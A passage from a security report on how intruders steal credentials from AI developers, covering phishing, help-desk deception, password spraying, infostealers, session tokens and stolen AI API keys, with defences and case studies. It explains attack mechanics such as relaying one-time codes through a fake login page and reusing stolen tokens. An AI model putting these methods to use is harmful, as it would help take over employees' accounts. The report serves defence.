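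Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which Kutscher describes as the standard policy. The median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days, so at least half lasted longer than 90 days. In those cases, victims who followed the standard policy had deleted the record of the first login before anyone started looking. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to network devices, went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The percentages for first steps include only cases where the first step is known, so they probably describe criminals better than spies.

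The 122-day figure also covers only intrusions that somebody found. An ongoing intrusion has no dwell time yet, and one in which the intruder copied some files and left may never be found. Secrecy keeps other cases out of the data, including most of the best-resourced state attacks known to RAND's experts. There is also no confirmed state theft of model weights to learn from.

Individual cases can prove that states use a certain route, but not how often other states use it or how often they try and fail. Mandiant describes an espionage group linked to China that placed BRICKSTORM on network devices and then used valid credentials, probably captured on one of those devices, to enter the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. A table of how intruders first got in would not count this as credential theft, even though the credentials opened the more valuable systems.

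### Expert estimates for a whole operation

Because data on states are so limited, RAND's expert scores for the 38 attack routes are a useful supplement. Four of the routes concern credentials: deceiving people, guessing or cracking passwords, using exposed credentials, and expanding access the intruder already has.

Each score refers to a whole operation, which can include many attempts, so the chance of success may be far higher than the success rate in a phishing test. For example, if a caller has a 2 percent chance of persuading a help desk to reset a login, a team that makes 100 such calls has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, of succeeding at least once. On RAND's scale, that operation would score 5, the highest possible. The calculation assumes that each call has the same, independent chance of success. If staff report the first suspicious call and their colleagues become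 more careful, later calls are much less likely to succeed.

The four scores also cannot be added together, because expanding access depends on first getting in through one of the other routes or an exploit. If an operation has a 60 percent chance of taking over an ordinary account and then a 60 percent chance of getting from there to a privileged one, its chance of doing both is 36 percent. A developer can lower that figure by improving its defences at either step.

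The scores assume a victim with only SL1 protection, so parts of each estimate may not apply to a developer with better defences. If none of the developer's accounts accepts a password alone, guessed and leaked passwords are much less useful. The estimate for deception may change less, because a caller who persuades the help desk to register a new second factor doesn't need to defeat the old one.

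## Phishing, telephone deception and account recovery

Phishing means sending someone a false message to trick them into giving up a credential or running malicious software. The message can come by email, text or phone call, and the target may be the account's owner or someone who can reset the account, such as a help-desk employee. A developer with hundreds of employees has to expect some of them to respond, but it has much more control over what the intruder gains, which depends mainly on how employees log in and replace lost credentials.

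### How a false login page gets past a one-time code

A fake login page imitates the company's own and records what the visitor types. One-time codes, sent by text message or generated by an app, are meant to make a stolen password useless on its own. They stop an attacker who found the password in an old leak, but not one who is in contact with the employee during the login.

In that case the false page acts as a relay. The employee types a password, which the intruder immediately enters on the genuine page. When the genuine site requests a code, the false page requests the same code from the employee, and the intruder passes it on before it expires. The genuine site then issues a session token to the intruder, because the password and code are both valid even though the employee typed them on the false page.

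A phishing-resistant key avoids this by including the site's address in the proof. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key generates two numbers for that site alone: a public one, which the site stores, and a private one, which stays on the key. At each login, the site sends a random value, the browser adds the address of the page it has open, and the key signs both with the private number. The site checks the signature with the public number and rejects the login if the address or the random value is wrong.

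On a phishing page, the browser gives the security key the phishing site's address. The device has no private key for that address, so it produces nothing the genuine site would accept. Even an employee who is fooled has no code to type or read out. This protection works only if the account accepts no weaker method. If the genuine login page offers a text-message code to anyone who claims to have lost the security key, the attacker can use the phishing page to ask for that code instead.

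### What each login method stops

The most detailed comparison of login methods, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), studied real attempts to take over Google accounts in early 2018. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity, known as a challenge. The paper covers 50,867 challenges to phishers who had stolen a password and 453 challenges to intruders who had individually targeted 214 accounts. It counts a challenge as successful whenever the intruder did not pass it, including when the intruder gave up or switched to another challenge.

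| Login method | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 | A false page can relay the code, and an intruder can take over the phone number |
| Code from an app | 94% ± 7 | – | A false page can relay the code |
| Prompt on the phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 | The owner may approve a login that someone else started |
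| Synced passkey | – | – | An intruder may take over the cloud account that stores the copies |
| Hardware key | 100% ± 28 | Two out of two | An intruder may persuade the company to register a new key |

(The percentages come from Doerfler and colleagues, with 95 percent margins of error. A dash means that they give no figure.)

Prompts did better than text messages, probably because a prompt shows the login's location and device type, so the owner may notice something wrong. Doerfler and colleagues also note that a text-message code may stay valid for hours or days, while app codes change every 30 to 60 seconds. An intruder might also trick the phone company into transferring the victim's number, and would then receive the codes directly.

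The figure for hardware keys was 100 percent, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as low as 72 percent. The stronger argument for keys is that a phishing page gets nothing from them that it can relay to the real site.

For a developer worried about states, the figures for targeted attacks are more relevant than those for ordinary phishing. Five independent attempts against text-message codes, each with a 24 percent chance of success, have a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Against prompts, at 10 percent per attempt, the chance is still 41 percent.

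Synced passkeys came into use after the study. They use the same kind of signature as a hardware key, so they protect equally well against false pages. But a cloud account copies the passkey's private number to all of the owner's devices. This makes a lost phone much less of a problem, but the passkey is only as safe as the cloud account, which may be a personal one the employer doesn't control. A hardware key is designed so that nobody can copy the private number off it. A developer could reasonably accept synced passkeys for ordinary work and require hardware keys for the accounts in its inventory.

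None of these methods, not even a hardware key, protects the session token after login.

### The same campaign at two companies

In the summer of 2022, intruders sent employees of many technology companies text messages with links to fake login pages. Two of the companies published reports that described the attacks in detail. They were Twilio, which provides text messaging and other communications services to businesses, and Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites.

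According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), a caller persuaded an employee to give up credentials on June 29 and used them to view some customers' contact details. Twilio ended this access within 12 hours. In mid-July, attackers who were probably the same people sent current and former employees hundreds of text messages with links to fake login pages, and some recipients entered their credentials. They used these credentials to access internal administrative tools. Twilio discovered the intrusion on August 4 and last saw unauthorised activity on August 9. It eventually counted 209 affected customers, up from its first estimate of about 125.

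Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received similar messages within a minute on July 20. Three of them entered their passwords. The fake login page also asked for a one-time code, but employees had none because every application required a hardware key. The attackers tried to log in with the stolen passwords and failed each time.

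Security keys were not the only difference between the two companies, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the keys stopped the attack. Cloudflare employees began reporting the messages almost at once, and the security team warned all staff within about ten minutes and reset the three stolen passwords within 50 minutes. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits for its defence. But its login records show that the intruders entered valid passwords and failed at the second factor, so the keys, rather than the quick response, stopped those logins. If Cloudflare had used codes that the intruders could relay, they could have gained access to all three accounts.

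After the breach, Twilio issued hardware keys to all employees, restricted some functions of its administrative tools, made session tokens expire sooner and required more training. The breach also affected other companies' second factors. The intruders added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for one-time codes. The identity provider Okta, which used Twilio to deliver some of its text-message codes, reports in *Detecting Scatter Swine* that it moved this traffic to another supplier. A developer that relies on text-message codes therefore also relies on the security of the companies that deliver them.

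### Help desks and account recovery

Once employees log in with hardware keys, an intruder may find it easier to deceive the people who replace those keys. Every company needs a way to help employees who cannot log in, and the need arises often. In an experiment that Google (2019) describes, 38 percent of users did not have access to their phone when the login required it. The recovery procedure is itself a way to log in, so if the help desk registers a new key for any caller who knows an employee's staff number, an intruder who learns that number can log in as the employee.

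Questions about personal details are a poor test of identity. Doerfler and colleagues found that phishers passed 74 percent of challenges that asked for the account's registered phone number, while legitimate users on new devices passed 65 percent. When the challenge asked where the owner had last logged in, phishers passed 90 percent and legitimate users 77 percent. Some legitimate users gave up without answering, but those who did answer were also wrong slightly more often than the phishers. The phishers had probably collected the answers from the victims along with their passwords. A caller who has prepared for weeks may likewise know an employee's manager, start date and current project.

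A sound procedure starts by making recovery rare. If each employee registers two keys and stores the spare separately, someone who loses one can log in with the other and cancel the lost key without calling anybody.

When an employee has lost both keys, the help desk needs proof of identity that a stranger could not learn or imitate. For accounts that can reach the weights, the employee can bring an identity document to an office and collect a new key there. An employee who works far from any office could meet a colleague who knows them or a trusted person sent by the company. Calling the employee back on the number in their personnel file is better than trusting an incoming call, but it fails if the intruder has taken over that number. A familiar voice is weak evidence because software can imitate it.

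The system also has to prevent a help-desk employee from finishing the reset alone. A skilled caller will claim to be senior, in a hurry or both, and if the only safeguard is a written rule, the employee has to resist that pressure every time. If the software requires a second person's approval and a waiting period, the employee cannot make an exception. During the wait, the system should send a notice to every device and address on record so that the real owner can object. After the reset, it should end all open sessions, cancel the old keys and withhold access to sensitive systems until a colleague has confirmed the change.

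Google's procedure for its users in 2018 followed some of these principles. Doerfler and colleagues report that it selected the strongest challenge available for the account, could require several in succession, and blocked attempts from high-risk devices and networks. Someone who failed a challenge could not switch to a weaker type. Google did not accept the weakest proofs for accounts with two-factor authentication.

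Such measures are slow, but a developer can limit them to the accounts that can reach the weights. In the invented example from the inventory, 63 accounts still could after the company had changed its service account. If 3 percent of employees lost both keys each year, these accounts would need about two recoveries a year. A day's delay and a trip to the office for each recovery are a small burden compared with the value of what the accounts protect. The ordinary help desk doesn't need the power to reset these accounts, and removing that power would take many people out of the inventory.

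### Requests to authorise an application

An intruder can also ask an employee to give an application access to their account instead of asking for a password. Many services let users connect outside software, such as a calendar tool that reads their email. The user logs in on the genuine site and approves a list of permissions, and the site then issues the application its own token.

A hardware key doesn't prevent this because the login is genuine. The address is correct, the key signs as it should, and the employee approves the request. The application's token may keep working after the employee changes the password, until someone revokes it.

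A developer can close this route by allowing only applications approved by its security team and sending that team all other requests. It should also review approved applications' permissions from time to time, since any application that can read a code repository or a mailbox belongs in the inventory. Some services also let users sign in a device without a keyboard by entering a short code on another device. An intruder can send an employee the code for the intruder's own device, so companies should turn this method off where they don't need it.

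### What training achieves

Many companies send their employees simulated phishing messages and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Two large field experiments tested whether this helps, and in both, the training helped much less than its popularity would suggest.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study conducted with a company of more than 56,000 people. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of those who fell for a message saw a voluntary training page. Thirty-two percent of the employees clicked on at least one message, and 25 percent went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

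The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the half without it. One possible reason is that the page made people feel safe, as 43 percent of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it said it had. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is much less certain than the result. The experiment did not test mandatory training.

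*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated phishing message a month for eight months in 2023. After clicking, a control group saw only an error page, while four other groups saw different kinds of training. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. There was no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how often they clicked.

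More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of failing later, but people who choose to finish may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this doesn't explain the whole difference, because employees who finished a static page showed no such improvement. Better training might therefore help somewhat if employees take it.

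The choice of message mattered much more than the training. The least successful message in the trial drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients and the most successful from 30.8 percent. A developer that reports a low click rate may therefore have careful employees or an easy test, and the only way to find out which is to compare the result with that of an untrained group that received the same messages. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven messages.

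Warnings and reports worked better than training. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, a short warning above the message reduced dangerous actions by two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998, and a longer explanation brought no significant further benefit. The company put these warnings only on its simulated messages, so employees may have learned to associate them with exercises. A real filter would also have to recognise a message as suspicious before adding a warning. Employees kept reporting messages throughout the 15 months, and the team estimated that of every 100 employees who received a phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it. About a tenth of the reports came within five minutes. An intruder can relay a code faster than that, but an early report lets the security team warn everyone else and close any account the intruder has opened.

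### Why one response is enough

If an intruder sends messages to 300 employees and each has a 2 percent chance of responding, the chance of at least one response is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8 percent. If training lowers the response rate to 1.5 percent, the chance is still 1 − 0.985³⁰⁰, or 98.9 percent. The expected number of responses falls from 6 to 4.5, which leaves fewer accounts to clean up but barely changes the chance that the intruder gets at least one.

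The company would need a response rate of about 1 in 2,850 to reduce the chance of at least one response to 10 percent. Neither trial suggests that training can achieve this.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one employee's response does not help predict another's. It does not require employees to be equally careful. If the average response rate stays at 2 percent, differences between employees make at least one response slightly more likely. In the extreme case, where six people always respond and 294 never do, the intruder is certain to succeed.

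The assumption fails when one cause affects many employees at once. Suppose a mail filter blocks the entire campaign half the time and otherwise lets it all through, and 4 percent of employees respond to the messages they receive. The average response rate is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one response drops to 50 percent. An early report has a similar effect on everyone who hasn't yet read the message. The 99.8 percent figure is therefore too high for a company with good filters and fast reporting, though it is about right for messages that reach everyone at once on their personal phones.

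Hardware keys prevent an attacker from opening an account with a phished password alone, though they don't make employees less likely to respond to phishing. At Cloudflare, three of at least 76 targeted employees responded, or about 4 percent, but the company lost no accounts.

### Phishing messages written by AI

Personalized phishing messages used to take time to write, so intruders reserved them for valuable targets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI removes this limit. They divided 101 volunteers, recruited mainly at universities, into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12 percent clicked its link. The rate was 54 percent for an email written by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own, and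 56 percent for AI emails that a person had improved.

With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54 percent has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the study can't show whether the AI or the experts were better. The comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and may have been more likely to click than employees at work. The difference from the ordinary email is large enough to take seriously, but the study measured clicks, not whether people gave up their passwords. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

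*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 7,700 participants. The system used a person's email address to collect personal information about them. According to Phishing Tackle, a phishing-training company, personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate and cost about three US cents each. These figures are second-hand and the company has a commercial interest in the subject, though the increase is consistent with the smaller study. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants also found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were, but they were rating examples in a survey, not dealing with messages in a busy inbox.

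Tripling the response rate hardly matters in a campaign against 300 people, because the intruder could already expect a response. It matters more for small groups. The hypothetical developer had 15 identity administrators who could reset other employees' logins. If an intruder writes to all 15, the chance of at least one response is 26 percent at a response rate of 2 percent, and 60 percent at a rate of 6 percent. Easy personalisation therefore adds most to the risk for the people whose accounts matter most, and they should get hardware keys first.

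AI can also help filter messages. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It recognised 97 percent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. With only 18 legitimate emails in the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent, which would be unworkable for a company that receives thousands of emails a day. An intruder can also revise a message until it passes the filter, as the researchers did with their own control email after several mail programs blocked it. Email filters do not cover text messages or phone calls, both of which worked against Twilio.

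BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers behind the 7,700-person study work, reports that they advise organisations to plan for personalised phishing to compromise some accounts eventually.

### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI

A group with suspected links to a state has already targeted an AI developer with phishing. In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had emailed OpenAI employees at their personal and corporate addresses while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*, the emails carried malware for stealing sensitive information, but OpenAI said its existing security controls had kept them out of corporate inboxes.

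OpenAI called the attempt unsuccessful, but no independent investigation has publicly tested that claim. OpenAI's statement about filters covers corporate inboxes but not personal ones, which a company usually cannot monitor. An AI developer has reason to care about both kinds of inbox, since LastPass's intruders obtained company passwords through an employee's personal computer. The emails also relied on malicious software instead of a fake login page, so hardware keys alone would not have been a complete defence.

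The Washington Times (2024) reports that OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source whose security team had seen SweetSpecter sending the emails. OpenAI then contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted. A filter can thus block a state's emails without anyone at the company realising who sent them, and a developer that doesn't investigate blocked messages may underestimate how often states try to phish its staff.

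The group was also using OpenAI's models for reconnaissance and research while it wrote to the company's employees. OpenAI (2025) later banned ChatGPT accounts that supported phishing by groups whose interests matched those of Chinese intelligence, with Taiwan's semiconductor industry among the targets. A developer can sometimes detect a phishing operation through such accounts, but not if the intruder uses another company's model or runs one privately.

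## Passwords, session tokens and keys taken from a developer's own systems

Phishing only works if somebody responds, but an intruder can also guess a password or copy a credential already on a laptop, in a code repository or in a mailbox. Employees then have no suspicious message to report, and the first sign of trouble may be a login that looks normal. Hardware keys protect against guessed passwords, but not against theft of credentials that work without a new login, such as session tokens and the stored keys that programs use.

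### Guessed and reused passwords

Most login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an intruder gets only a few guesses at each one. Password spraying avoids the lock by trying one or two common passwords on many accounts. If one employee in 1,000 uses a certain common password, trying it once on each of 2,000 accounts has an 86 percent chance of opening at least one, and no account records more than one failure.

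Reused passwords are even easier to exploit. If an employee uses the same password at work and on a shopping site, thieves who break into the shopping site get the work password, which succeeds on the first attempt. A company can reject passwords that appear in known leaks, but it cannot see which passwords employees use on other sites. A second factor stops both methods if every account requires one. Old and forgotten accounts are the most likely to lack one, and Russian intelligence found such an account at Microsoft.

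### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its systems by password spraying in late November 2023 (Microsoft, 2024). Its security team detected the attack on January 12, six or seven weeks after the break-in. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the group guessed the password of an old account that did not have multifactor authentication. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users. The group tried a small number of accounts, made few attempts on each, and sent its traffic through internet addresses it shared with ordinary users.

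The group used a test account to take over an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. The intruders then created more applications and a new user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes. They read the email of a very small percentage of employees. According to the disclosure, which Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024) quotes, these included senior leaders and members of the cybersecurity and legal teams. The group was initially looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself.

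Microsoft's test account lacked multifactor authentication, which the company says its current policy would require. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked how a test account could have access to executives' email at all. That question matters more for an AI developer, because multifactor authentication would have stopped an attacker who had only guessed the password, but someone who took over the account in another way would still have found the application and its permissions. If Microsoft had started from the mailboxes and listed everything that could access them, it would have found the application, and then the accounts that controlled it. A developer should check access to its weights in the same way, looking for problems such as an abandoned research project that can still read checkpoints.

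Closing the test account might not have removed the intruders either. Microsoft notes that applications of this kind can let an intruder keep access after losing the original account.

### Infostealers and the Snowflake thefts

An infostealer is malicious software that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a device. It often comes with another download, such as a pirated game. Its operators sell the stolen data as "logs", one for each infected machine, and buyers search these for companies that interest them. The stolen credentials can still work after the software is removed, so the owner also has to replace them.

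A series of thefts from customers of the data-storage service Snowflake in 2024 showed that such a password can remain useful long after it is stolen. A criminal group that Mandiant calls UNC5537 gathered the customers' passwords from several old collections of infostealer logs. Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues* reports that some of the passwords came from contractors' computers. Cybersecurity Help's *UNC5537 hackers target Snowflake customers for data theft and extortion* (2024) adds that some contractors also used these machines for games and pirated software.

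The group then logged in as the customers' staff would, copied their data and demanded money. One of the passwords had been stolen in an infostealer campaign in November 2020 and still worked more than three years later. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 customers and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, found no breach of Snowflake's systems. Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to his part in the Snowflake campaign. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that he also admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers.

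As at Microsoft, the affected accounts did not require multifactor authentication. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* adds that some customers had not changed their passwords for up to four years, and that the accounts had no network allow lists, which accept logins only from approved addresses. TechTarget reports Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the group used had appeared in earlier leaks. Customers who monitored such leaks could have replaced many of the passwords before the group used them.

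During the campaign, customers could leave the second factor off. Snowflake (2024) later announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. An AI developer that uses outside services for its data needs to check the second-factor setting on each one, because its own identity provider does not protect outside accounts that have separate passwords.

These thieves wanted money, but a state can buy the same logs. A state seeking one developer's weights would have no use for most of them, but a single log from an employee's home computer might be enough.

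### Why a stolen session skips the second factor

A website checks the second factor once, during login, and afterwards usually checks only the session token. If the token is not tied to a particular device, the site cannot distinguish the employee's browser from a thief's, because both send the same token.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* gives an idea of how many tokens are in circulation. Okta examined logs from 5,871 infected machines. A seller had released the logs for free in August 2026 to attract subscribers. About 71 percent of the machines held session tokens for Google accounts, and 94 percent of these tokens had not expired. The logs also contained 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 (29 percent) had not expired.

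An unexpired token may still fail because the provider may have cancelled it or accept it only from certain IP addresses. The Google figures also combine work and private accounts, and Okta sells a product that detects stolen sessions. Even so, tokens are clearly easy to obtain, since these are free.

Many services limit the danger of token theft by issuing access tokens that expire after a few minutes to an hour. But the browser also holds a longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens without another login, and an infostealer can copy that too.

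In 2024, Google strengthened its browser's encryption of sensitive data to protect credentials saved on the device, but according to Okta, infostealer developers quickly found ways around it.

### Keys in code, and credentials found after a break-in

The quickest way to give a program the key it needs is to paste it into the code. Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, and anyone who receives a copy of a notebook also gets any key saved in it. Deleting the key from the latest version is not enough because repositories keep earlier versions, so the owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

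Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that some infostealers now search for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. Programs use API keys to access online services, such as paid AI models. Okta found only 24 working keys for AI services in its sample, far fewer than the session tokens, but an API key may never expire.

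An intruder with access to one machine can search it for credentials to others. Email often contains them, because colleagues send each other passwords and keys. After an intrusion like the one at Microsoft, a company therefore has to replace every credential in the stolen messages, including those belonging to customers and suppliers.

UNC6508, an espionage group that Google links to China, broke into REDCap, a system for managing research data, at North American research organisations (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). In one case it installed a program that collected credentials and survived software upgrades. The group later used stolen credentials to access an administrator account and forward selected emails to itself. Google discovered the group in late 2025 but, as CyberScoop reports, traced its earliest known intrusion to September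 2023.

The group has also targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). Its patience and interests make it a better example of the threat to an AI developer than the Snowflake thieves are, although requiring a second authentication factor on every account would have hindered both.

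Defenders may have little time to cancel an exposed key. Google's researchers found a server that sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. In another case, criminals who had broken into a company's cloud used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

### The market in stolen AI access

Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models. A thief takes over an account or API key, then uses the model or sells the access. According to Mitchell's summary of Google's September 2026 report, the average price of such accounts on criminal markets more than doubled during the year. LB.ua reports that Google's researchers found access on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent, and that some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks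 the account. Techzine reports discounts of 40 to 60 percent for an earlier campaign. The price increase suggests strong demand, but it could also mean that providers block stolen accounts faster, so the number of thefts can't be inferred from it.

In one case from May 2026, an intruder appears to have been reselling access to AI models. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that the intruder used a company's long-lived cloud key to access the models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many of the requests appeared to come from the intruder's own customers, and the company would have had to pay for those that succeeded. Okta mentions an AI testing firm that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key.

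Symantec, another security company, set up a decoy disguised as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for settings files. One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an AI agent. The agent was to find new targets and steal their credentials, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Stolen access lets such a group stay anonymous and avoid a ban while someone else pays for the attack.

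Other thieves take computing power. In an intrusion that Google described, someone used an exposed access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to enter a company's cloud, start machines and request more graphics processors. Google also suspects UNC6508 of running a freely available AI model inside its victims' clouds, where AI companies could not monitor the group's requests. Training clusters are an obvious target for this kind of theft. A developer should treat any unexplained job on a cluster as a possible intrusion, even if it costs little, because the job may be able to read checkpoints.

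Customers of a paid model can query it but cannot reach the files that hold its weights. Someone who buys a stolen Claude or ChatGPT account gets only a subscriber's access, so they cannot copy the model.

The answers have some value to a competitor, which can train its own model to imitate them, a method known as distillation. Google says it regularly sees coordinated attempts to distill its models, some using more than 100 million prompts. The resulting model resembles the original to some degree, and making it takes computing power and skilled staff.

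Google's report also mentions the theft of models. In one case Mandiant investigated, intruders stole a healthcare organisation's own AI model and drug research and demanded a ransom. Developers who read about "stolen AI credentials" should check whether the account belonged to a customer or to someone who could reach the model's files.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

A stolen key works until it expires or its owner cancels it, so its lifetime matters most when the theft goes unnoticed. The table uses Mandiant's median detection times, which are 14 days for all cases and 122 days for espionage. It assumes that the thief takes the key on the first day of the intrusion and that the company cancels the key as soon as it detects the intrusion.

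| Key | Works for the thief if detection takes 14 days | Works for the thief if detection takes 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for a year, stolen when new | 14 days | 122 days |
| Valid for a year, stolen at a random time | 13.7 days on average | 101.6 days on average |
| Valid for an hour, stolen when new | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Valid for an hour, stolen at a random time | 30 minutes on average | 30 minutes on average |
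| Valid for an hour, but the thief can renew it | 14 days | 122 days |

How long a thief can use a stolen one-year key depends almost entirely on how quickly the company notices, whereas a one-hour key stops working within an hour even if nobody notices. In a typical espionage case, which goes unnoticed for 122 days, a new one-year key would give the thief access for 2,928 times as long as a new one-hour key.

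A key that expires after an hour may still give a thief enough time to steal a model. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 4.5 terabytes in that time. Short-lived keys therefore protect weights much better if the network also limits how fast data can leave.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of short lifetimes, which is that an intruder may be able to obtain new credentials when the old ones expire. In the CrowdStrike case, the intruder used a long-lived key to obtain temporary credentials, so their short life offered little protection. A stolen refresh token has the same effect, as does an infostealer that remains on a laptop and copies each new token. Protection therefore depends on the lifetime of the longest-lived credential that the intruder can use to obtain others. A developer gains very little by replacing one-year keys with one-hour keys if it leaves a permanent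 key on the same machine to renew them.

The company also has to remove anything the intruder created. Midnight Blizzard's applications had their own permissions, and Ticong notes that resetting a password does not remove new machines, scheduled jobs or forwarding rules. She recommends ending active sessions and replacing exposed credentials before the cleanup, since the intruder could otherwise use them to return.

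### What the defences cost

Short-lived credentials need a system that continuously issues new ones. If that system is down for longer than a credential lasts, jobs across the cluster lose access to their data, and a training run may stop. A longer lifetime reduces that risk but gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential. Short lifetimes also mean that employees must log in more often. A developer could require a new login every hour for copying weights and once a day for ordinary work, so that most people would hardly notice.

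Binding a session to a device limits the use of copied tokens. The device holds a private key that is hard to copy, and the browser must regularly prove that it still has the key, so a copied token soon stops working on another machine. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports this method, but each website must also add support, and Okta reports that few have. Until more do, a developer can accept sessions only from its own network, although this slows connections and occasionally locks out people who work remotely. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls an employee's laptop and works through it.

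Programs don't need stored keys if the cloud or cluster can confirm their identity. The platform tracks which job is running on which machine and gives that job a short-lived token on request, so nobody has a key to paste into a notebook. Switching mainly takes engineering time, because someone has to change every program that reads a key from a file, and some outside services accept only stored keys. Any code that runs inside the job can also request or copy the token. Techzine reports that a credential-stealing program called Dustmaker took such identity tokens from automated build systems on GitHub and used them to publish software that passed authenticity checks. For the same reason, replacing the shared service account's stored key with these tokens in the invented example would not have kept the 260 engineers from the weights.

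Scanning for exposed secrets is the cheapest of these measures. Software searches repositories, notebooks and chat messages for strings that look like keys, and can block a file containing one before it enters the repository. It detects keys with a standard format but may miss an ordinary password, and it produces false alarms. If a scanner flags 1,000 strings a month, 50 of them genuine, and staff spend five minutes on each, checking them takes about 83 hours a month. Thieves can run similar scanners on anything that becomes public, so the developer also needs a way to cancel a key at once without interrupting the programs that depend on it.

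Finally, a developer can allow access only from laptops whose software it controls. This would have prevented many of the Snowflake thefts, in which the passwords came from computers outside the company's control. Assuming $2,000 each, laptops for 200 contractors would cost $400,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Objections will probably be more about the restrictions than the cost, because researchers often need unusual software and may have to wait for approval to install it.

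The rule also has to cover transfers between private and work devices. Fixed Intel relays Google's account of a cryptocurrency theft in which North Korean intruders first compromised a developer's personal device. They then moved to the work computer through a direct file transfer, and from there to the company's cloud, where they collected more credentials. The work computer's connection to the cloud was legitimate, so checking only that the device belonged to the company would not have kept them out.

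## Credentials taken through suppliers, software packages and identity providers

Attackers can steal a developer's credentials from another organisation that holds them, even if the developer guards every account it issues. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, a figure that includes breaches through flaws in their products. A developer can keep an inventory of its suppliers' accounts, but the inventory can't show how well each supplier protects them.

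### How a supplier's breach spreads

An intruder who takes over the login a supplier uses to support a developer's machines appears to be doing maintenance. If support engineers log in through the supplier's system, the supplier decides whether they need a hardware key.

When a supplier's application connects to its customers' accounts, the supplier stores the tokens for those accounts in its own systems, so one break-in can expose many customers' data.

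Programmers build most software from packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Installing a package can immediately run its code with the permissions of the person or program installing it, so a malicious version can read any key they can read. Packages also depend on other packages, so an engineer who chooses one may install dozens that nobody at the company has looked at.

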